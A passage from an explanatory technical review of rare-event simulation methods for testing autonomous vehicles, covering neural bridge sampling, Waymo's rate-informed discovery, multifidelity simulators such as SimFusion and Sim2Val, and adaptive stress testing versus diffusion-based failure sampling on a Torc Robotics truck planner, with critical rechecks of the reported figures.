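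This still works badly if the failing scenarios form a thin, curved region, because the ball keeps rolling out of it. After each stage, the method trains a normalizing flow, an invertible neural network that warps the space until the current scenarios resemble a round, bell-shaped cloud. Moving around in the warped space is easier. Warping also makes neighbouring stages overlap more, which improves the estimate because each factor is calculated by comparing samples from two neighbouring stages.

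The method chooses β so that each stage multiplies the probability by about α. It therefore needs about log p / log α stages, or ten if p is one in a million and α is 0.25. A failure a thousand times rarer adds only five more. For K stages with N scenarios each, the mean squared relative error is at most

2KD/N,

where D is at least 1 and grows as neighbouring stages overlap less. With K = 10, D = 2 and N = 1,000, the typical error is at most 20%. However, the bound assumes that N is large and that the scenarios have moved around enough to represent every stage properly.

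In their autonomous-navigation experiment, Sinha and colleagues compared two neural-network drivers that take only images as input in CarRacing, a simulated racing task. Each scenario is a track described by 24 numbers. The two drivers earn almost the same average reward, 903 and 899. A run counts as a failure if the reward is 150 or less. Every method had the same simulation budget, between 50,000 and 100,000 runs, and the team repeated each estimate ten times.

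| | AttentionAgentRacer | WorldModelRacer |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate failures per million runs | 25 | 9.5 |
| Relative variance, plain Monte Carlo | 1.09 | 0.95 |
| Relative variance, multilevel splitting | 1.02 | 0.82 |
| Relative variance, bridge sampling without warping | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Relative variance, neural bridge sampling | 0.23 | 0.12 |

Neural bridge sampling reduced the variance about 5-fold for one driver and 8-fold for the other. Its estimates still varied by 48% and 35%, but they were precise enough to show that WorldModelRacer fails less often. Almost all the benefit came from warping. Multilevel splitting was barely better than random testing.

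A simulator can supply exact gradients only if it can calculate derivatives through everything that affects the safety metric: the traffic, the sensors, the driving software and the motion of the car. CarRacing could not do this because it draws its images with a rendering engine, so the team fitted a Gaussian process to the results and used its gradients instead. A tester could also measure a gradient by changing one parameter at a time, but each gradient would take 25 runs for a CarRacing track and 429 for a scenario on the simulated Interstate 80. Even exact gradients are misleading where the safety metric jumps from one value to another.

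### Failures that are both likely and new

*Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling* (Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues, 2024), from the self-driving company Waymo, defines *rate-informed discovery* as finding failures that are likely to occur on the road and unlike those already found, while also estimating the failure rate.

The scenarios are 44,911 short recordings of real driving. Neural networks summarise the start of each recording in 12 numbers, and a Gaussian process uses these to predict the safety metric. If the predicted chance of failure is P, the remaining uncertainty is P(1 − P), which is 0.25 for a chance of 50% and about 0.02 for a chance of 2%. The method next simulates the recording whose result should most reduce the average uncertainty across all the recordings. A busy junction that resembles 500 other recordings is therefore a better choice than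 an equally uncertain but unusual recording, because the result helps to predict all 500. After the method has simulated similar junctions, simulating another reduces the uncertainty only a little.

In the test, each recording came with 32 simulated continuations by a driving planner. The team took the shortest time to collision in each continuation and used the 25th percentile of these 32 values as the safety metric. They set the threshold so that 1% of the recordings, about 449, counted as near-accidents. The method used the equivalent of 50 full evaluations for learning, then sampled 2,246 recordings for the estimate, favouring those with a high predicted chance of failure.

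| Method | Near-accidents found | Relative error of the estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo, as reported | 5% | 37% |
| Cross-entropy method | 10% | 21% |
| Waymo's method with full evaluations only | 39% | 10% |
| Waymo's method with some cheaper evaluations | 51% | 9% |

The team reports that the method found ten times as many problems as plain Monte Carlo and cut the variance 15-fold. The first figure is sound, but the second is too high. With 2,246 recordings drawn uniformly and a rate of 1%, plain Monte Carlo should have a relative error of 21%, but the reported baseline had 37%. This is probably because the baseline used random scores to decide how often to draw each recording, which makes the weights uneven for no benefit. Compared with uniform sampling, the method cuts the variance about 5-fold.

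The cross-entropy method concentrated on some failures and neglected the rest, but it had very few runs to learn from. The Waymo team did not run multilevel splitting, but calculated that it would need at least 30% more simulation for the same precision.

The team also chose how strongly to favour dangerous recordings by testing several settings on the same data. A tester who doesn't know the answers can't do this. A near-accident rate of 1% is also high. If a planner failed in 1 of every 100,000 recordings, a collection of 44,911 would probably contain no failure for the method to find.

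### A low estimate with a small margin of error

The most serious risk is that the sampler misses an entire group of failures. Suppose the controller in the braking example has a second fault and also crashes if the car ahead brakes unusually gently, with a value below −3.5, because it detects the slowing too late. This happens once in 4,300 runs, about seven times as often as the crashes from hard braking. But a first round of 1,000 runs has a 79% chance of including no such crash, in which case the sampler moves towards hard braking.

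The final sampler, with its mean at 4.23, would produce a value below −3.5 less than once in 100 trillion runs. After 10,000 runs, the tester would estimate a failure rate of 1 in 31,600, with an apparent error of about 2%. The true rate is 1 in 3,800, more than eight times higher. The estimate is still unbiased in theory, because a crash from gentle braking would have a weight of about 20 billion, but the tester would never see such a crash.

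Arief, Huang and colleagues prove in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) that this can happen in a similar example, and that the data will usually show no sign of it. They consider multilevel splitting vulnerable too. If a fault appears only in scenarios surrounded by safe ones, the search may discard every scenario near it in the first round.

The highway results are consistent with such an error. At seven of the eight thresholds for which O'Kelly and colleagues print results, the cross-entropy estimate is lower than the best available estimate from random runs. The largest relative gap is for the camera controller, where the cross-entropy estimate is 190 dangerous runs per million and the random estimate is 432. Chance could explain the pattern, since the random estimates for that controller are imprecise and the thresholds overlap. The CarRacing experiment can't show whether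 neural bridge sampling gives low estimates either. Two million random runs contained only about 50 failures of one driver and 19 of the other, too few for an accurate reference, so the team reported how much the estimates varied but not whether they were too low.

One remedy is to give the sampler a separate component for each group of failures, but the tester has to know where the groups are. Newer samplers based on diffusion models, such as the one Wang and colleagues tested, can represent several groups at once, but they have to learn the groups from simulated runs.

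Arief, Huang and colleagues instead calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. They train a classifier to mark a region that contains every failure, then estimate how often scenarios fall inside it. The bound is guaranteed only if making a failing scenario more extreme never makes it safe. The controller with two faults doesn't meet this condition, because braking a little harder than −3.5 prevents the crash.

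The bound can also be loose. Arief, Cen and colleagues (2022), in *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties*, simulated a car with one vehicle cutting in ahead and another following close behind. The car crashed about twice in 100,000 runs. Estimating the upper bound to a relative error of 20% took 13 times fewer runs than plain Monte Carlo, but the bound was 5 times the true rate. A refined bound took 11 times fewer runs and was 2.5 times the true rate. Estimating the crash rate itself took only 2.4 times fewer. Part of the bounds' advantage is an artefact, because a 20% relative error allows a larger absolute error when the number being estimated is larger.

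A simpler precaution is to draw a tenth of the scenarios from the base distribution. No weight can then exceed 10, so a single surprising crash can't dominate the estimate. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes error bounds that hold for a limited number of weighted runs, and such bounds are much tighter when the maximum weight is low. But the tester still needs enough runs from the base distribution to find the failures the other runs miss. In the braking example, 10,000 runs would include 1,000 from the base distribution and have a 21% chance of revealing the second fault, while 100,000 runs would have a 90% chance. If the second fault occurred once in a million base-distribution runs, even 100,000 runs would have only a 1% chance of revealing it.

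## Cheap and expensive simulators together: emergency braking, cut-ins and recorded city driving

A tester can also save time by using a less detailed simulator for some of the runs. A detailed simulator calculates how tyres and suspension behave and generates the camera images or lidar readings that the driving software has to interpret. A crude one moves the cars with a simple formula and gives the software the exact position of everything around it. Engineers call how close a simulator is to reality its *fidelity*. Most runs in a search end safely with plenty of room, and a crude simulator is often good enough to show that, but the tester has to know when to trust it.

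### False alarms and missed failures

The simulators can disagree in two ways. In a false alarm, the car crashes in the cheap simulator but not in the expensive one, perhaps because the simple formula makes the car brake too weakly. In a missed failure, the car passes in the cheap simulator but crashes in the expensive one. This can happen when the lidar detects a pedestrian late, since the cheap simulator has no lidar.

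Missed failures are worse than false alarms because they take far longer to find. Suppose a tester runs 10,000 scenarios in the cheap simulator and 100 of them fail. Re-running those 100 in an expensive simulator at five minutes each takes about 8 hours and exposes every false alarm. Finding the missed failures would mean re-running the other 9,900, which would take 34 days and cancel the time saved. False alarms and missed failures can also mislead an evolutionary search, which breeds new scenarios from the false alarms and discards dangerous ones that look safe in the cheap simulator.

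Even two detailed simulators can give different results. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020), Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues repeated the 2016 search by Ben Abdessalem's team for failures of the pedestrian warning system, this time in a second commercial simulator. The search found dangerous scenarios in both simulators, but the results shared only one condition for failure, a car speed above 72 kilometres per hour. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) recommends re-running at least the final failures in a second simulator. The experiments below instead assume the expensive simulator is correct, so their "validated" failures could still be artefacts of that simulator.

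### Predicting when two simulators will agree

Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, trained a classifier to predict whether a cheap and an expensive simulator will give the same verdict on a scenario. Their tool, also called SimFusion, works like this:

1. Run a set of scenarios in both simulators and record whether the verdicts match.
2. Train the classifier to predict the probability of a match from the scenario's parameters.
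3. Breed new scenarios with the genetic algorithm NSGA-II.
4. Run a scenario in the cheap simulator if the predicted probability of a match is above 80%, and in the expensive one otherwise.
5. Use the results to select the next parents, and repeat from step 3.

This classifier only has to predict whether the extra detail would change the verdict, which the team considers easier than predicting how the car will drive, as a surrogate model must.

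Both driving systems tested, Autoware Mini and FrenetiX, also run on real vehicles. The tests of Autoware Mini, a complete driving system, covered emergency braking for a pedestrian and a slower car cutting in. They used CARLA as the expensive simulator and the simple simulator that comes with Autoware Mini as the cheap one. The tests of FrenetiX, a motion planner, covered a highway lane change, with BeamNG.tech as the expensive simulator and CommonRoad as the cheap one. The cheap simulators were only 1.8 to 4 times faster than the expensive ones.

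The team compared SimFusion with searches that used only one simulator and with a surrogate-assisted search. The surrogate predicted each scenario's fitness, and the search skipped the run in the expensive simulator if the prediction was clearly above or below the failure threshold. Each search had 3 hours for braking, 2.5 for cut-ins and 6 for lane changes. The table gives averages over six searches, counting only failures that the expensive simulator confirmed.

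| Method | Braking: failures / scenarios tried | Cut-in: failures / scenarios tried | Lane change: failures / scenarios tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap simulator only | 17 / 663 | 0 / 613 | 6 / 273 |
| Expensive simulator only | 76 / 360 | 129 / 320 | 16 / 70 |
| Surrogate-assisted | 164 / 310 | 88 / 825 | 37 / 267 |
| SimFusion | 247 / 410 | 177 / 305 | 44 / 118 |

Averaged over the three situations, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as the expensive-only search and 1.6 times as many as the surrogate-assisted one. It also used 31% fewer expensive runs than the expensive-only search. The number of failures it found ranged from 1.4 times the expensive-only search's total for cut-ins to 3.2 times for braking.

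### The extra failures did not come mainly from speed

Faster runs explain little of this gain. SimFusion tried only 14% more scenarios than the expensive-only search for braking, and 5% fewer for cut-ins. It found more failures because a larger share of its scenarios failed. For braking, that share was 60%, compared with 21% for the expensive-only search.

The classifier explains only part of that. When the team replaced it with a random choice of simulator, SimFusion still led by 17% for Autoware Mini and 22% for FrenetiX. On lane changes, random choice must therefore have found about 36 failures, more than twice as many as the expensive-only search and about as many as the surrogate-assisted one. Sorokin and colleagues conclude that the gains come from learning where the expensive simulator is needed, but judging by these figures, most of the gain seems to have come from mixing the simulators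 at all. The search also seems to face a different landscape in each simulator, so mixing the two might lead it out of an area where it would otherwise have stayed, although the experiment doesn't test this directly.

The classifiers' accuracy was also modest. The best F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 0.87 for braking, 0.86 for cut-ins and 0.75 for lane changes. The simulators agreed on 78.5% of the paired scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX. If the F1 scores treat agreement as the positive class, a classifier that always predicted agreement would score 0.88 for Autoware Mini and 0.77 for FrenetiX.

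Nearly all the agreement was on safe scenarios. Both simulators produced a failure in only 1.7% of the paired scenarios. The paper states that missed failures were much more common than false alarms, but the percentages in one of its footnotes imply the reverse. Either way, the cheap simulators reproduced at most a quarter of the failures in the expensive ones.

The team also took a sample of scenarios that SimFusion had marked as passing using only the cheap simulator, and re-ran them in the expensive one. There, 20% of the braking scenarios and 16% of the lane changes failed. SimFusion ran about 170 braking scenarios per search in the cheap simulator, so it may have missed around 30 failures in each search, compared with the 247 it found.

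SimFusion's failures covered more kinds of behaviour than those found by searching with only the expensive simulator. For braking, they covered 94% of the clusters, compared with 60%. But they were less evenly spread across the clusters, with an entropy of 43% compared with 80%, so many of the additional braking failures probably resembled one another.

### Counting the paired runs

The search times in the table leave out the runs that trained the classifier. The team ran 592 scenarios in both simulators, and the paired runs for Autoware Mini took 7.4 hours, more than twice as long as a braking search. They spread this cost over their six braking searches, which raises the average time per failure from 44 to 62 seconds. A team that runs fewer searches gets less benefit:

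| Braking searches that share the paired runs | SimFusion, time per failure | Expensive simulator only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 s | 142 s |
| 2 | 98 s | 142 s |
| 6 | 62 s | 142 s |

SimFusion therefore saves time overall from the second search onwards. The times exclude the runs in the expensive simulator that confirmed failures found in the cheap one, so the saving may start slightly later. A new version of the driving software could change where the simulators agree, and the team would then need new paired runs.

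These failures were common. Even the search that used only the expensive simulator found one in about a fifth of its braking runs. For a controller that fails once in 100,000 scenarios, 592 random pairs would almost certainly contain no real failure. The classifier would then learn where the simulators agree on safe driving, but not which failures the cheap simulator misses.

### Correcting an average with cheap runs

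A tester can also use the value of the cheap simulator's safety metric, not only its pass-or-fail result. If the expensive runs happen to include unusually easy scenarios, those scenarios will also look easier than average in the cheap simulator, and the tester can adjust the expensive result to account for this. Statisticians call this method *control variates*.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, give a formula for n scenarios with both results and k more with only the cheap one. It is equivalent to

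corrected average = F + β · (G′ − G),

where F and G are the average expensive and cheap results over the n paired scenarios, and G′ is the average cheap result over the other k. The best β is k/(k + n) times the slope of the line that predicts the expensive result from the cheap one. With that β, the variance of the estimate is

1 − ρ² · k/(k + n)

times what it would be without the cheap runs, where ρ is the correlation between the two results. If k is much larger than n, a correlation of 0.9 removes 81% of the variance, but a correlation of 0.43 removes only 18%. Luo and colleagues measured 0.43 when they compared two kinds of simulation of recorded drives through intersections, using whether the time to collision fell below one second. In another experiment, they combined 138 real drives through intersections with 781 extra simulated ones. The correlation was above 0.9, and the correction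 removed 83% of the variance in the estimated average distance to the closest vehicle.

A tester can't use an average over all driving to choose which scenario to run next. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies the correction to a small neighbourhood of similar scenarios around each candidate. Each neighbourhood has few results from the expensive simulator, so the method uses predictions from a neural network trained on all of that simulator's runs so far.

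For example, let danger range from 0 to 10, with failure at 6 or above. For four scenarios near a candidate, the network predicts 2.5, 4.5, 5.5 and 7.5, and the cheap simulator gives 2, 4, 6 and 8. Both sets average 5. Twelve more scenarios nearby average 7 in the cheap simulator. The network's prediction rises by 0.8 for each extra point in the cheap simulator, so β is 0.8 × 12/16 = 0.6. The corrected danger is

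5 + 0.6 × (7 − 5) = 6.2,

and the candidate now counts as a likely failure. If the cheap results had no correlation with the predictions, β would be zero and the estimate would stay at 5.

The correction makes the local average less noisy, but Parashar and colleagues acknowledge that it does not remove the network's bias. If the network wrongly predicts that every scenario in the neighbourhood is safe, β will be close to zero and the cheap simulator can't correct the mistake.

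### Favouring unfamiliar scenarios

To avoid finding the same failure repeatedly, Parashar and colleagues first select candidate scenarios by *mutual information*, which measures how much learning one fact reduces uncertainty about another. They group the scenarios that have already been run in the expensive simulator. The two facts are which of these groups a candidate belongs to, if any, and whether running it would reveal a new region of the scenario space.

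The example below uses their formulas with one existing group. A typical member of the group lies one unit from its centre. For simplicity, a candidate that belongs to the group never reveals a new region.

| Distance from the group's centre | Chance that the candidate belongs to no group | Chance of a new region, if it belongs to no group | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 53% | 12% | 0.06 bits |
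| 2 | 88% | 88% | 0.30 bits |
| 4 | 99.97% | almost 100% | 0.004 bits |

The method prefers the middle candidate. The nearest would probably reveal nothing new. The farthest gets the lowest score because it almost certainly belongs to no group, which leaves hardly any uncertainty to reduce. Parashar and colleagues write that the term favours scenarios far from those already run, but their formulas do this only up to a certain distance. The search could therefore leave out a very unusual scenario until it has moved closer to it.

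In each round, the method keeps the candidates with the highest mutual information and drops those whose corrected danger is below the failure threshold. It then groups the remaining candidates into one cluster for each run in the round, runs the scenario nearest the centre of each cluster, and retrains the network.

### Recorded drives in nuPlan

The main driving experiment used nuPlan, a public collection of recorded drives. Each scenario was a recording encoded as 384 numbers. The test that took less computation was open-loop replay, in which the other road users follow fixed paths. The other was closed-loop simulation, in which they react to the car. A run failed if the time to collision fell below 0.3 seconds. A neural network can learn from the closed-loop runs how danger depends on the scenario, with the replays as extra evidence.

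Each search had 170 closed-loop runs, 20 random and 150 chosen five at a time, and the team repeated it four times. On average, 32% of the runs failed, compared with 20% to 27% for the baselines. The baselines included random sampling, a search for the worst scenario in each cluster, and the rate-informed discovery method of Sinha and colleagues at Waymo, which was the strongest at 27%. This comparison may understate the Waymo method's performance, because its Gaussian process had 384 inputs instead of the original 12.

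Parashar and colleagues report finding up to twice as many failures as the baselines, but the advantage varies greatly between tasks. They also tested a four-legged robot that has to walk at a set speed, with simulation as the cheap test and the real robot as the expensive one. A third task is detecting vehicles in real driving images from KITTI, with synthetic copies of the images as the cheap test.

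| Task | Share of runs that fail | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | 32% | 27% with the Waymo method |
| Robot, speed error of at least 0.7 | 60% | 50% with the Waymo method |
| Robot, speed error of at least 0.8 | 30% | 30% with the Waymo method |
| Robot, speed error of at least 1.0 | 20% | 0% with the Waymo method |
| KITTI | 24% | 14% with extra network predictions in place of the cheap tests |

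The robot results come from only two repeats of 30 runs each. The KITTI result is the clearest evidence that tests that take little compute help, because both versions used the same number of samples for each estimate.

On nuPlan, the low-compute replays didn't increase the number of failures. When the team set β to zero, so that the method ignored the replays, the share of failing runs rose slightly, from 32% to 35%. The failures were a little less varied without the replays, but the difference was small compared with the variation between repeats. The lead over the baselines must therefore have come mainly from the network and the selection of varied scenarios.

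This is because the average correlation between the cheap simulator's results and the network's predictions near failures was only about 0.15 on nuPlan, compared with 0.5 on KITTI. A correlation of 0.15 can reduce the variance by at most about 2%. Replay is probably least informative in the most dangerous scenarios, because the outcome of a close encounter depends on how the other driver reacts. A tester should therefore measure the correlation among dangerous scenarios, since a good correlation over ordinary driving may not hold there.

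### Starting from the end of a crude collision

For scenarios with a disturbance at every step, a cheap simulator can supply a complete collision as a starting point. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, first use reinforcement learning to find a collision at a pedestrian crossing in a crude simulator. They then adapt it to a detailed one with the *backward algorithm*:

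1. Replay the crude collision's disturbances in the detailed simulator, stopping 10 steps before the end.
2. From there, train a neural network to choose disturbances that cause a collision.
3. When a batch of runs includes a collision, move the starting point back 4 steps and continue training.
4. If a batch limit passes without a collision, move back anyway. After five such moves in a row, reject the crude collision as a false alarm.
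5. Stop when the network can cause a collision from the beginning of the run.

Each stage is fairly easy because the network has already learned how to finish the run from a slightly later point. The early stages are also short, so rejecting a false alarm often takes little simulation.

The team tested four differences between simulators, using the same simple braking controller as in the earlier crossing experiments. The table shows the number of simulator steps until the first collision. The "direct" search uses reinforcement learning in the detailed simulator from the start. In the last column, the network starts with what it learned in the crude simulator.

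| What the crude simulator simplifies | Crude steps | Detailed steps: direct | Detailed steps: backward | Detailed steps: backward, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of 0.5 s instead of 0.1 s | 25,600 | 44,800 | 19,760 | 15,230 |
| Positions and speeds rounded to one decimal | 57,200 | 46,800 | 13,320 | 2,840 |
| No smoothing of sensor readings | 112,000 | 44,800 | 18,600 | 2,750 |
| Simple sensor errors instead of simulated lidar | 100,000 | 135,000 | 6,330 | – |

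The backward algorithm needed 5% to 44% as many detailed steps as a direct search, or 6% to 34% with pretraining. These percentages exclude the crude steps. In the smoothing experiment, the algorithm without pretraining used 112,000 crude steps to save 26,200 detailed ones, so it saves time only if a crude step is more than 4.3 times as fast as a detailed one. None of the faster simulators in the SimFusion experiments had that large a speed advantage. In the lidar experiment, the same algorithm would save time even if both kinds of step took equally long.

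Pretraining was less reliable than the table suggests. In other cases, the pretrained network found no collision while a network without pretraining did, perhaps because the pretrained one had settled on a narrow range of disturbances. Koren and colleagues recommend trying the pretrained network first and starting again without pretraining if it fails.

They also ran the method on DriveSim, a detailed commercial simulator from Nvidia, where it found a collision after 4,060 steps, which took 10 hours. At that speed, the 44,800 steps of a typical direct search would take more than four days. They did not run a direct search on DriveSim, so the actual time saved is unknown.

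### Failures that appear only in the expensive simulator

The backward algorithm searches near a collision found in the crude simulator, so it is unlikely to find a failure that has no counterpart there. Koren and colleagues accept this because they want one likely and instructive failure, but they warn that the same bias could lead to seriously underestimating the failure rate.

A tester can check for missed failures by re-running some of the cheap simulator's passes in the expensive one. Choosing the passes with the smallest margins will find more failures per run, but will miss those caused by something the cheap simulator leaves out, such as a sensor that fails in low sun. To find those, the tester needs a random sample of all the passes. If 300 randomly chosen re-runs produce no failures, then by the rule of three the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the cheap simulator's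 passes would fail in the expensive one. Lowering that limit to 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 expensive runs, as many as plain Monte Carlo needs without a cheap simulator.

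## A commercial self-driving truck: collisions that random simulation missed

At the pedestrian crossing, adaptive stress testing found collisions involving a controller that the testers themselves called unsafe. In July 2026, Warner and colleagues, from Stanford University and the trucking company Torc Robotics, reported using the method to test planning software that Torc intends to sell. They compared it with random testing and *diffusion-based failure sampling*, which trains a generative model to produce dangerous sensor errors.

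The commercial software tested was still in development. Torc's *The collaboration aims to advance autonomous trucking safety through cutting-edge AI research* (2025) gives 2027 as the year of market entry. Torc supported the study, and three of its nine authors work there. The planner generates possible paths, chooses among them using a hierarchy of rules, and then adjusts the chosen path for safety and comfort. Torc is now moving to a system that learns perception, prediction and planning together, according to FreightWaves' *Torc Robotics takes autonomous trucks into Michigan’s snow and ice*, so the results may not apply to the trucks Torc eventually sells.

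### A vehicle that is not where the truck sees it

The truck drives along a simulated highway and another vehicle cuts in ahead. At every time step, the tester adds an error to the position that the truck perceives for the nearest vehicle. The errors are normally distributed around zero, with standard deviations in metres of

σx = 0.02x + 1 along the road and σy = 0.00625y + 0.2 across it,

where x and y are the distances to the other vehicle in each direction. If it is 50 metres ahead and 3.5 metres to the side, the standard deviations are 2 metres and 0.22 metres.

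This noise is enough to make a simple controller collide. The Intelligent Driver Model, the car-following formula that Koren and colleagues modified for the crossing, collided in 40.1% of random runs, though at a relative speed of only about 1 metre per second. Torc's planner had no collisions in 2,000 random runs.

### Is the noise an upper limit?

Warner and colleagues use this noise as an upper limit instead of measuring the truck's actual sensor errors, because those have complicated, skewed distributions that are expensive to measure and change with the hardware. They argue that the truck should be at least as safe with any sensor whose errors stay within the limit.

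The argument limits how large the errors typically are, but not how long they last. The model draws a new, independent error at every step, so errors in opposite directions largely cancel out. If each error has a standard deviation of 2 metres, the average of 25 has a standard deviation of 0.4 metres. A sensor whose error has a standard deviation of 1 metre is twice as accurate at any one moment. But if its error stays the same for all 25 steps, its average error also has a standard deviation of 1 metre, which is 2.5 times the model's.

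Real perception errors do persist. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) recommends treating them as time series, because light conditions and the state of the tracking software carry over from one moment to the next. A perception system can also stop detecting a vehicle altogether, which the truck's noise model doesn't include.

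A tester can fit a more realistic model to data. In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) ran Apollo's perception software on 1,000 recorded street scenes and compared its output with the objects' labelled positions. For each zone around the car and each level of visibility, they estimated the size of the position errors and the chance that an object missed at one moment would still be missed at the next. In simulation with the camera-only version of this model, Apollo came within a metre of a jaywalking pedestrian in 99.2% of 500 runs, but it never did with the lidar version. They attribute the camera result to position errors, since the camera detected the pedestrian about as often as the lidar did. That supports testing position errors on the truck, but the model must be refitted whenever the sensors or the perception software change.

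### Learning to generate dangerous errors

A *diffusion model* is the kind of neural network behind many image generators. During training, a program takes an example and repeatedly mixes in a little random static until nothing recognisable is left. One such step replaces each value x with

√(1 − β) · x + √β · ε,

where ε is a random number from a standard normal distribution. If β is 0.02, a step keeps 99% of the value and adds static with a standard deviation of 0.14. The network learns to undo these steps. To generate a new example, it starts from pure static and removes a little at a time.

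Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, applied this to sequences of disturbances. Their network also receives the safety metric that each sequence led to, so a tester can later ask for a sequence that leads to a distance of 2 metres, or zero. The search goes as follows:

1. Draw sequences from the base distribution, run them and train the network on the results.
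2. Set a threshold at the distance that the least safe fraction α of the runs reached.
3. Ask the network for new sequences, with target distances spread evenly between the threshold and a collision.
4. Run them. The network will often miss its target, so record the distance that each sequence really led to.
5. Retrain the network on the sequences that came within the threshold, including those from earlier rounds.
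6. Lower the threshold to the distance that the least safe fraction α of the new runs reached, and repeat from step 3 until it reaches a collision.

The falling threshold resembles the one in the cross-entropy method. Asking for a particular distance speeds up the search. On a test problem with two parameters, it cut the average number of rounds from 8 to 4.

For the truck, Warner and colleagues started with 500 random sequences, trained the network, ran 500 sequences the network generated, and trained it again. They set α to 30%.

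### 284 collisions and nine

They compared diffusion sampling with a version of adaptive stress testing in which a neural network chooses the errors. The network earns the log-likelihood of each error as a reward. It loses 5,000 points if the run ends without a collision, plus 1,000 for each metre of the smallest distance during the run. After training, the methods gave these results:

| | Random testing | Adaptive stress testing | Diffusion sampling |
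|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Runs with a collision | 0% | 94.6% | 3.1% |
| Computing time | 26.2 hours | 5.5 hours | 3.9 hours |
| Computing cost per collision | – | $0.023 | $0.518 |
| Average log-probability | – | −2,870 | −1,491 |
| Average severity | – | 165 | 115 |

Severity is the square of the relative speed at impact. The average severities correspond to relative speeds of about 46 kilometres per hour for adaptive stress testing and 39 for diffusion sampling. The figures for diffusion sampling come from only nine collisions, so the method's true collision rate could be between about 1.4% and 5.6%.

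Neither percentage is a failure rate for the truck. Although the paper's title refers to importance sampling, Warner and colleagues don't weight the collisions to estimate how often they would occur under the noise model. Only the random runs provide evidence about that rate, and they limit it to about 0.15%. Because the true rate is unknown, so is the number of runs that guided search saved. If the rate were 1 in 1,000, 2,000 random runs would have a 13.5% chance of finding no collision, and random testing would need 1,000 runs on average to find the first one. Diffusion sampling used that many for training alone. If the rate were one in a million, both guided methods would have saved an enormous number of runs.

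### What the log-probability means

The log-probability is the sum of the log probability densities of the errors up to the collision, so a value closer to zero means a more likely sequence. At the noise levels for a vehicle 50 metres ahead, an ordinary random error contributes about −2, so a total of −1,491 would correspond to roughly 740 steps of ordinary noise. To reach −2,870 in the same number of steps, the errors would have to be about 1.7 times as large as ordinary noise.

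Later collisions could also explain part of the gap, since every extra step lowers the total log-probability, but they can't be the main reason during training. Adaptive stress testing runs took less computing time than diffusion runs in training (32 seconds compared with 47), yet their log-probability averaged −4,506, compared with −1,496 for diffusion.

Warner and colleagues describe the diffusion collisions as about as likely as ordinary random runs, yet 2,000 random runs produced no collision. Both can be true because the log-probability depends on the size of the errors and not on their direction. A sequence of 50 errors that all point left has the same density as one with errors of the same size in random directions, but random errors would all point left only about once in 10^15 sequences. A collision can therefore have an ordinary log-probability and still require a pattern that random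 testing almost never produces.

The figures may greatly understate how often a real sensor would cause such a collision, because the 50 leftward errors are independent in the noise model. A single fault, such as a badly aligned camera, would produce all of them.

### Mode collapse

Adaptive stress testing causes a collision in nearly every run because it has learned a pattern of errors that works, but it receives no extra reward for finding a second pattern. Suppose that misplacing the vehicle to the left and misplacing it backwards both cause a collision, with equal total rewards. A network that always misplaces the vehicle to the left receives as much reward as one that alternates, and trying a new pattern risks losing more than 5,000 points. The search therefore tends to settle on variants of one failure, which researchers call *mode collapse*.

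A diffusion model is instead trained to reproduce the variety in its examples, so if a third of the dangerous sequences place the vehicle behind its true position, about a third of the model's output should too. Its examples also begin as random draws from the noise model, which keeps the errors at a plausible size. Adaptive stress testing has to learn plausible sizes from the reward, in which the penalty for missing a collision can outweigh the penalty for an improbable error. When the team reduced the fixed part of the penalty for missing a collision from 10,000 to 1,000, the average log-probability rose from −5,360 to −2,124, but the share of runs with a collision fell from 96% to 72%.

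The best evidence that diffusion sampling finds more varied failures comes from systems other than the truck. Delecki and colleagues used plain Monte Carlo to collect 1,000 true failures for each of five tasks. For one task, a simulated lunar lander, this took two billion runs. They then measured coverage, the share of true failures that closely resemble at least one generated sample.

| Method | Lander: samples that fail | Lander: coverage | F-16: samples that fail | F-16: coverage |
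|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 3% | 41% | 0.2% |
| Diffusion sampling | 67% | 88% | 69% | 98% |

The F-16 task tests an automatic system that pulls a fighter jet out of a dive. On the lander, adaptive stress testing had the higher failure rate but missed nearly all the kinds of failure that random simulation had found.

Warner and colleagues report that the truck's diffusion collisions were also more diverse, but they did not measure diversity. They could not calculate coverage because they had no true failures for comparison, and they grouped only the collisions from adaptive stress testing. Nine collisions would also be too few to reveal many kinds of failure.

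### The runs before the evaluation

The time per collision in the results table excludes training and the search for good settings, in which the team tried 15 configurations of adaptive stress testing with 300 runs each. The last row below includes both, assuming that a run in the settings search took as long as a training run.

| | Adaptive stress testing | Diffusion sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Runs to choose settings | 4,500 | none reported |
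| Training runs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Evaluation runs | 300 | 300 |
| All runs per collision in the evaluation | 20 | 144 |
| Computing cost per collision in the evaluation | about $0.23 | about $2.25 |

Both methods still need very little computation, but adaptive stress testing needs ten times the published figure per collision. The settings search was also necessary, because two of the four learning rates, which control how much the network changes after each batch of data, led to collisions in only 3% of runs, while the other two did so in 96%.

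A tester who needs just one collision could stop much sooner. In training, 87.7% of the 1,000 runs with adaptive stress testing ended in a collision, so the first came by run 124 at the latest. This suggests that collisions are easy to cause once the errors are allowed to be larger than the noise model would normally produce. Random noise with twice the standard deviation might cause them too, but the team did not try this, so it isn't clear how much of the success came from learning.

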